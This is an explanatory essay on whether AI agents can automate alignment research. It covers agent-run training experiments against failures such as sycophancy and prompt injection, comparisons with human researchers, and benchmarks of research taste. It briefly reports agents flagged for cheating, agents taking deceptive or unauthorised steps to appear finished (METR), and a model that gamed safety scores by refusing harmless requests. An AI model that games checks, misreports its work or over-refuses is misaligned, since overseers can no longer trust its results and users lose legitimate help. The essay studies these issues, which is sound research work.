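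Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40% overall, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

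The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 methods for cheating, but none of the reported winners.

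The models' scores on a test of following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Anthropic writes in its summary that the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the check meant to catch such losses could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents' winning methods also made models little or no safer than their mid-ranked methods did. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), a mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to show whether safety gains level off as benchmark scores rise.

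In a test closer to how a developer might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4. But the agent was optimising the Petri score directly, and the main experiment had used that score as an independent check. Anthropic's full training also has to prevent many problems that these ten categories do not cover.

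### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to describe a training method in writing, and could use AI tools to search for papers and write up the idea, but not to come up with it. The research team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

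The human ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. If a run produces about 150 methods in 48 hours, 6.4 hours is enough for roughly 20 attempts.

The researchers, however, had only one attempt at each idea, so they could not adjust it after seeing which benchmark had failed to improve. The geometric mean made this a severe handicap, since an idea that worked on two benchmarks and did nothing for a third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. One participant had warned that too small an update would "score zero just like a broken one", and described the suggested settings as starting values to tune.

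On deception, the size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the best of the agents' many attempts with the average of a few human ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which means that idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap without any testing.

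That idea was also similar to the agents' best method. Both trained the model to answer questions under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than just contradict people. Both methods belong to a line of published work on consistency.

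Taking the best of about 150 attempts also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation gave their measured scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would still appear about 8 points better than it was. This cannot explain the whole result, because the winners also did well on benchmarks that were not used to choose them, but it could affect the comparison where a human idea scored almost as well.

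The participants may not have been the strongest people in the field either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and resources. A person with two or three years' experience has also had little time to build the judgement that the accumulation view is about.

For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest. It is stronger evidence that many attempts can replace good choices than that the agents choose well. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus computing time for the experiments. One human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. When a trial takes half an hour and the score is informative, a developer gets much more for its money from the agents.

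### Starting from a human idea

Another experiment in the August study is a closer test of whether human expertise adds anything. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a single human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully, measure it and try to improve it, but they could also borrow from other sources and abandon the idea if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

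This removes one source of unfairness in the earlier comparison, because the human ideas were now tested repeatedly. The ideas still gave the agents no detectable advantage, but with only about four runs of each kind per failure, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues then compared teams of five agents working on jailbreaks. Some teams had no human idea, some shared one, and in others each agent started from a different one. They ran each condition seven times. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences could have been due to chance.

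The variety in the agents' methods helps explain why. At first, the teams with five ideas spread their attempts across the equivalent of 3.7 equally used kinds of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all the teams used the equivalent of only 1.3 kinds.

In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a good deal. The April directions were vague, which may have left agents more room to find something that works, whereas the August agents received complete proposals. The August agents were also newer and started with a literature survey. But the April finding comes from one team in each condition, so the August result deserves more weight.

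At least two things could explain why the human ideas did not help. The agents may already have known what the researchers knew, since a researcher who spends a day writing a proposal draws mostly on published work. Or the starting point may matter little when an agent can make many attempts and see the score each time. If so, even an excellent idea would save the agents only the few hours they needed to find one as good.

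As Chen and colleagues point out, every agent could still read the literature, so neither explanation means that expertise is worthless. The experiment also tested only advice given in advance. Experienced supervisors often help students by noticing a misread result and telling them to change course, but no researcher watched the runs to do this for the agents.

### What the agents took from the literature

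Chen and colleagues removed parts of the set-up one at a time and reran the agents on sycophancy to see which parts mattered. The scores below are the best after 150 attempts.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Forum, literature review and internet | 23.3% |
| No forum for sharing results | 17.1% |
| Forum and literature review, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum, but neither literature review nor internet | 20.7% |

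Among agents without internet access, removing the literature review lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. This suggests that written expertise helped, but each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same condition could change the score by more than the differences in the table. Agents without internet access also scored six points higher than agents with every resource. This is probably noise, since it is hard to see why more information would lower the score.

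The experiment also could not remove what Opus 4.8 had learned in training, so the 20.7% does not measure how well a capable model with no knowledge of alignment research would score.

The agents' choice of methods is better evidence that they depended on the field's knowledge. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one answer over another. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from one established training technique to another about halfway through because it worked better.

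Forbidding some of these techniques greatly reduced how much of the gap agents closed. On sycophancy, agents that could train the model only by having it imitate example answers closed at most 6%. Agents that could also train it to match a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents with no such restrictions closed 26.4%. The unrestricted agents' best method altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to match the altered copy. Human researchers had already developed the parts of this method, and the agents found a good way to combine and tune them. Each result again comes from a single run, though the differences are much larger than those in the table. The experiment did not test whether an agent that had never read about these techniques might have invented something like them.

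The agents may have stayed close to the literature because it was a good guide, or because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising, and the agents still found methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was less safe.

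The August results fit the argument that most of the knowledge an alignment researcher needs is in print, at least for problems like these. The agents worked without live advice from experienced people but drew heavily on their published work.

### Choosing what to score

Human expertise also went into the scoring. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the models' answers to check that it measured the intended behaviour. They also required several benchmarks for each failure, because gains on one may not carry over to others. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on a second and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

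Experience also helped the researchers foresee that a model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In the experiments on larger models, they therefore rejected any method that made the target model do this. In one week-long run, the highest-scoring model scored 48, while the best one that passed every check scored 22. The higher-scoring model had become too reluctant to answer harmless requests, and without the refusal check it would have won despite being less useful. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the run's 73 rejections.

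Both studies deliberately avoided the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues group the April study with tests that a program grades, rather than with open-ended research. The agents' success therefore does not show whether they could have designed the tests themselves.

An experiment at Meta and several universities suggests that guidance matters more for that kind of work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build benchmarks of AI research skills. The agent wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, using AI models' results on the tasks and criticism from an AI reviewer. A good benchmark had to be hard for current models but still valid and solvable.

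Without guidance, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy. Claude Opus 5, which had taken no part in making it, scored 98 out of 100. In other runs, a person told the agent what to measure. One topic was whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer answers the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the benchmark the agent made from a one-sentence brief, and 66 on the one it made from detailed instructions. On a second topic, recognising research ideas that others had already tried without success, detailed instructions lowered Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84. On a third, finding faults in training code, Li and colleagues found that advice during the work helped as well.

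This is consistent with the August result because the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve and could discover by trial what a human adviser might have told them. Li and colleagues' agent could measure how hard its tasks were, but it also had to judge whether they were worth solving. However, the two studies used different models, and Li and colleagues made only one run without guidance. The detailed instructions also came with selected source material, so part of their advantage may have come from that material rather than from the researchers' advice.

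## Whether AI can judge which research is worth doing

People chose the problem in all of those experiments. To make that choice itself, an AI system would have to tell a promising project from a poor one before anyone has run it. Nobody can test this skill directly, because nobody has a list of research projects ranked by how much they would have achieved. Tests built in 2025 and 2026 used stand-ins for the right answer, such as experts' preferences, citations or the verdict of a judge with hindsight. The models' performance depended heavily on which stand-in was used.

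### Predicting which proposal researchers prefer

The TASTE test relies on researchers' preferences. To build it, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have led to these proposals, and the team discarded some questions and added its own. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a monitoring system's designers had not tested for. For each of the final 45 questions, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals, and AI graders and a supervised AI agent cut these to three. The agent favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which the team thought made the selected proposals better but less novel.

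Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the resulting 135 proposals from 1 to 5. A 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time alignment researcher, and a 1 meant a typical idea from a language model. Four researchers read each set of three proposals, scored each proposal alone, discussed the proposals in pairs and then revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

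Before discussion, when two researchers each preferred one proposal to another, they chose the same one 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement between researchers from different discussion pairs was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and about 80% when they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores.

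The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that meet both conditions. Each label is the preference of one confident researcher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. They left out some pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times, and leaving out different pairs would have given an estimate anywhere from 70% to 82%.

### How the models scored

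Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, and scores had little to do with how new or capable a model was. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%), which were among the best models on general tests of agents. The five models released by February 2026 averaged 50%, and the ten released in June and July averaged 52%.

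With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The 19 scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, as expected if every model had guessed. The best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60%, so Fable 5's lead by itself is weak evidence of skill.

Other results also suggest that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% with more effort when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both settings. Fable 5 also scored 62% on the 52 pairs that remained after Baig and colleagues removed the four most repeated proposals. Human agreement on those pairs was about 70%.

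The instructions mattered as much as the effort. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each of five models matched the label. In the first three columns, the models had to predict a particular researcher's choice. In the last column, they had to choose the better project themselves.

| Model | No criteria | With the raters' criteria | With criteria and examples | With criteria, own judgement |
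| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 59 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 66 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 53 | 55 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 54 | 47 |

Reading the raters' criteria raised Fable 5's score by 14 points. Examples of the researchers' past ratings and comments helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 worse. The models' explanations suggest that the examples were not more useful because many models looked for simple habits, such as which training techniques a particular researcher liked, and focused less on why the researcher had thought a project worthwhile.

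Baig and colleagues also found two biases. Some models chose differently when the order of the two proposals was reversed, with average shifts in their stated probabilities as large as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the criteria not to. This bias reduced accuracy most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs that answered different questions, but on only 31% of the pairs that answered the same one. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There are only 18 such pairs, so this is a gain of about three pairs per model.

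Developers could probably correct this second bias, the habit of sticking closely to the question, without improving a model's judgment about research. The habit is useful in an assistant, and training may have strengthened it. Some of the gap between models and researchers may therefore come from that training.

### Good judgement or agreement with a group

TASTE's labels are opinions, so the human score of 77% measures how often researchers agree. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the researcher who supplied the label and the one who checked it judge independently and are equally likely to pick it. They would agree 77% of the time if each were right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. By the same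 reasoning, the first-round agreement of 53% would mean that a researcher working alone was right about 62% of the time, though on pairs that were often much closer.

If the researchers share a mistake, however, a model with better judgement will lose marks for avoiding it. Nobody has carried out the 135 projects, so nobody knows which would produce useful results.

Several features of the test make a shared outlook likely. All ten researchers came from two connected communities, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. Six of them supplied all 92 labels, and one of those six supplied 38. The scale defined a good proposal as one that a senior researcher might have written, and the agent that helped select the proposals favoured those that resembled senior researchers' work. An excellent but unusual idea could therefore have been passed over during selection or rated too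 low.

The raters had also had little time to learn from results. Sourbut argues that taste comes from seeing how experiments turn out, and a researcher with six months' experience may have finished only one four-month project. More experienced raters might have agreed more often, or they might have held conflicting views more firmly.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. But in 23%, the researchers made different factual predictions, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and in another 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease. A test of taste can settle the factual disputes only if someone runs the experiments, and it may have no way to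 settle the disputes about weight.

The labels seem to reflect a preference for novelty. When models rated each pair for novelty, their ratings correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices. Their importance ratings correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23 with those choices, but at 0.56 to 0.83 with the models' own. So the models could identify the more novel proposal, but novelty did not affect their choices, while it apparently did affect the researchers'. A model that learned to favour novelty would score higher on TASTE. That could be an improvement in judgement, since repeating what others have done is a common waste of effort, or the model could just be imitating the preferences of ten people.

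People judged research proposals poorly in a small trial that Baig and colleagues ran in December 2025. They had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the two they thought best, and submitted them to the meeting that chose projects for Anthropic's fellowship, without revealing who had written them. One came 37th out of 74. The other came last, although three researchers had chosen it from the 40.

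The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers whose agreement Baig and colleagues measured had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. TASTE shows that most models, working alone, do not match the confident views that one group of fairly junior researchers formed in conversation. That result is useful to a developer who wants a model to replace those researchers' feedback, since the model would need to match them. It is much weaker evidence that the models would choose worse research.

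### Judging arguments

Models do much better at judging arguments, which is a large part of conceptual alignment research. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into one score, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the highest possible result. Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, give or take 2.1 points. Leading models' scores had risen steadily since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

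The main test, which makes up 60% of the index, comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). It consists of short texts that defend positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, with objections to each text. Experts rated how strong, correct and central each objection was, and gave it an overall rating. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.

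One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection almost no credit, because the premise only reports what she believes. They gave nearly full marks to the objection that "all her beliefs are true" is itself partly a moral claim. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, accepted the first objection and rated its strength at 0.9 out of 1. It recognized that the premise describes a belief, but did not conclude that this undermines the objection.

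Another 20% of the index measures consistency, such as never considering "A and B" more probable than A alone. The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, of which Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. Because experts disagree somewhat about arguments, Cooper and colleagues think even an ideal model would score about 85 on the main test. That puts the maximum for the whole index at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

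The index shares some of TASTE's weaknesses. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. In an early version of the collection, the objections written by models were mostly weak and the long ones written by the team were nearly always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style. But the collection is far larger than TASTE, and its raters agree more closely. Their task was easier, because they had to judge whether an objection defeats a stated argument, whereas a rater of research proposals has to guess what an experiment will find and whether anyone will care.

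Since Opus 5 led on the index but was near chance on TASTE, judging arguments and judging proposals may seem to be separate skills. The evidence for this is thin. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error on each TASTE score at about ten points, so Opus 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 61%, a range that includes Fable 5's score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real nine-point difference between two models, a test would need roughly 470 independent pairs, five times as many as TASTE has. (It could manage with fewer if the models tended to make mistakes on the same pairs.)

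Opus 5's result also depended on the instructions. It scored 51% when asked to predict which project a particular researcher had preferred, but 62% when asked to choose the better project itself. That 62% tied with Haiku 4.5 for the highest score among the 19 models when they used their own judgement. Opus 5 may have fairly good taste but be bad at guessing other people's, or its true accuracy may be about 56% in both cases, with the difference due to chance. The comparison suggests that a model can be the best available judge of arguments and still judge proposals less well than the researchers. Even this is uncertain, because Opus 5's true accuracy could be 72% rather than 62%, and the researchers' could be 70% rather than 77%.

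### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a project, such as what to try next after a puzzling result. Anthropic tested models on such decisions using records of its own researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, with access to how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

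Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would match the researchers overall only if they went wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%), and researchers at a leading company probably go wrong less often than that.

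The check also makes it less likely that Claude, as the judge, simply preferred suggestions from other Claude models, since they would then have won more often in the second set. But the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out and had to imagine the result of the model's suggestion, because nobody had tried it. This puts the researcher at a disadvantage in the first set and the model in the second.

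The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure because the moments and the method of judging stayed the same. The rise is about twice the standard error expected if the two results came from separate samples, so it is probably real. It shows that newer models are better at spotting a way out of a bad position. They may have improved less at recognising a good position and leaving it alone.

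According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, had access early in the year to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It set agents eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, the agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. When the work was hard, they also often took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish it or appear to have finished it, which makes such agents poor judges of their own research, even if they can judge other people's well.

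More recent models have improved quickly at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight unpublished problems typical of AI development. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so the models' programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

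TasteVal measures experimental taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a certain score. If an expert needs 40 chip-hours and a model needs 20, the model's taste is twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5's taste was 2.3 times as good as the experts', with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. By this measure, the best models' taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

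When Sherburn compared final scores instead, performance kept doubling about every 15 months, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be correct. Suppose an expert scores 70 after 20 hours and 72 after 40. A model that reaches 72 in 20 hours has twice the expert's taste by TasteVal's measure, but it is only two points ahead of the expert's 20-hour score. A developer short of chips would care about the time saved, while one who wants a better final result would care about the two points.

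TasteVal and TASTE give such different impressions partly because their tasks were so different. In TasteVal, Sherburn set the problem and how it would be scored, and a model could use the results of each experiment to choose the next. In TASTE, a model read two short descriptions and was never shown the outcome. An agent that is good at correcting its course may not need to be good at judging a plan in advance. The August study of alignment failures is consistent with this, since its agents did well by trying things and watching the score. The TasteVal problems were also about making AI more capable, and people building a test of experimental taste for alignment would first have to agree on what to score.

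### Choosing the question

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist, judging the choice of question separately from the design of the study. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but most of them did not choose better questions. A Chinese news report on the test, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), names the scholar as Jim Snyder. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of comparisons on design, compared with 9% for GPT-4. But no OpenAI model won more than half on choice of question, and the newest did worse than some of the cheaper ones. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder at choosing questions.

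Published papers are a demanding standard for research questions, because scholars publish only a selection of their ideas. They may be an easier standard for study design, because social science methods have become stricter over time and a model trained on recent work may beat an older paper simply by using newer techniques. The size of the gap between the two skills is therefore uncertain. Still, the models improved a lot at design and only a little at choosing questions, which is hard to explain unless the two skills depend on partly different things.

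*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models' proposals resembled what researchers did next, while Hall and Myers compared the quality of ideas, so its results need not contradict theirs. *IdeaTaste* gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took, but were far behind on the specific approaches. A field has only a few broad directions but many possible approaches, so even a very good proposal is unlikely to match a published one. The method also counts an idea as a miss if it is better than any that researchers in the field had.

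Citations are another possible stand-in. In TastyBench, an early test that Baig and colleagues cite, models had to rank 38 reinforcement learning papers from early 2024 by how quickly they went on to gather citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all equally bad when they saw only a summary of each paper's main idea. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real one when it could read the whole introduction and methods section, but those often contain hints about how well the idea worked. No people took the test, so it cannot show whether the models were worse than experts. Papers also gain citations for being fashionable or convenient. An alignment paper that correctly showed a popular method to be unsafe might gather fewer citations than the paper that introduced the method.

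The most direct stand-in for a research idea's worth is the result of testing it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a 2025 paper whose lead author, Jiaxin Wen, later led the weak-to-strong study, describes training models to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Experimental results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the ideas, and a model trained on them could in principle learn to choose better than the people training it. But the results show only which idea did better on a chosen measure, not whether that measure was worth improving, which the alignment researchers in Baig and colleagues' recordings often disagreed about.

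### Whether taste comes with general ability

For experiments on a fixed problem, taste seems to improve with general ability. The best models overtook human experts on TasteVal within a year of starting to improve quickly, and newer Claude models made better suggestions in Anthropic's sessions. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have also risen with each generation of leading models. Nobody reports having trained the models for these tests, though developers do train them heavily on related work, such as long programming tasks in which an agent must decide what to try next.

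The ability to choose what to work on is much less closely linked to general ability. TASTE scores hardly changed between models released nine months apart, while the same models improved rapidly at almost everything else. With 92 pairs, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but gains as large as those seen elsewhere would have shown up. In the political science test, OpenAI's newest models were excellent at design but still scored below half on choosing questions.

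One pattern suggests that judging research well depends on more than general ability. Fable 5 scored highest on TASTE, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the only model that clearly beat the human standard at choosing political science questions. The two tests differed in subject, judges and kind of task. If this is not a coincidence, Anthropic's models have something that helps them recognise worthwhile questions in more than one field, and OpenAI's equally capable models lack it. The cause could be the models' size, their data or the way Anthropic trained them. Any of these would be good news for automation, because taste that carried over from political science to alignment would not require a career in alignment.

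Fable 5 went from 46% to 60% when it was given a few pages of instructions containing the raters' criteria, and most of the other models improved too. This is also evidence against the idea that taste has to develop slowly from experience. Much of what the models lacked was apparently knowledge of what this group of researchers valued, which can be written down. The examples, a list of past scores with brief comments, should have conveyed the part that is harder to write down, but they helped some models and made others worse. They are probably a poor replacement for working alongside someone with good judgement.

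Companies still rate their models below their own researchers overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates both models well below the company's researchers and engineers in AI development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early "no". The published TASTE scores cover models released up to July 2026, and the first index scores date from August, so neither set includes Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Since Opus 5.5 did so well on TasteVal, its TASTE score would be a good test of whether experimental taste comes with the ability to judge proposals.

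The most plausible reading is that general ability gives a model a good deal of research taste when it can act, see the result and adjust, but that judging projects in advance takes some separate training. Developers can provide that training for short projects by running many of them and recording which ideas worked. When a project's value depends on the behavior of much more capable models, there are no results to record yet, so developers would have to train on the opinions of people like the ten who rated the TASTE proposals. They could not find out where those people were wrong.

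## What each view implies for handing alignment research to AI

Developers can hand over alignment research only when AI systems are good enough at it, and forecasts of when that will happen differ partly because they are about different abilities. An AI system may be able to write all of a company's code years before it can choose the company's experiments. It may also learn to choose experiments that make AI more capable before it can choose ones that make AI safer.

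### A forecast that separates coding from taste

The AI Futures Model, by the team behind *AI 2027*, forecasts coding and research taste separately. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a company's research progress depends on how many experiments it runs and how much value it gets from each. AI that writes code increases the number of experiments, and AI with better research taste increases the value of each.

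Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a month. Automating the coding might let it prepare 1,000, but if it has enough chips for only 200, its output can at most double. Making each experiment twice as valuable would double the output again without more chips. The team therefore expects that if AI research ever speeds up very sharply, better research taste will be the main cause.

The model's first milestone is an *automated coder*, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human AI researchers obsolete. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the team, gave median dates of 2030 for the first and 2031 for the second. His colleague Eli Lifland put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three.

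The third milestone is a *superintelligent AI researcher*, which is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. Suppose the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, meaning they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The superintelligent researcher would then be nine standard deviations above the median. If every three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, it would have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's taste.

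But nobody has observed a researcher nine standard deviations above the median. If every three standard deviations instead added 2.7 to the median's taste of 1, the best human would still be at 3.7, but the superintelligent researcher would be at only 9.1. Data on human researchers can hardly distinguish between these two possibilities. Cubing the ratio also magnifies any error in it, since 2.5 becomes about 16 and 5 becomes 125. The team says that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

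How fast AI taste improves is even less certain. The team estimated this from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures, so the model partly assumes the claim in dispute, that general ability is enough. The model also relies on a guess about how much skill at choosing experiments goes with a chosen length of coding task, a method Kokotajlo says he is not very comfortable with. Direct measurements now exist, but they don't settle the rate. On Sherburn's TasteVal, the best models' taste doubled every three months by one measure and every 15 months by another.

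These rates determine whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In the model's median case, if only taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. If the first took six months, five would take almost four years. In 38% of the team's simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. In the team's earlier model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before, so five would take less than 17 months if the first again took six.

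The earlier model also predicted full automation of coding three to five years sooner. The team changed its forecast more because of faults it found in the old model than because of new evidence. For example, the old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find. In January 2026 the team corrected another mistake, which made the new forecasts slightly slower again. A date that can move by several years when the team corrects its assumptions is a poor basis for scheduling a handover.

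### What the companies report

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) found large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates.

| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
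| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

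The 25% figure is hard to explain on the feedback view, because code that runs models is fairly easy to test for correct output and speed. Perhaps such code depends on unpublished details of OpenAI's systems, as the accumulation view would predict. But OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) says that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, which must also depend on such details.

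In that September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

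High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That share could be small even if agents plan well and people often ask them to plan, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for the next project takes thousands of lines.

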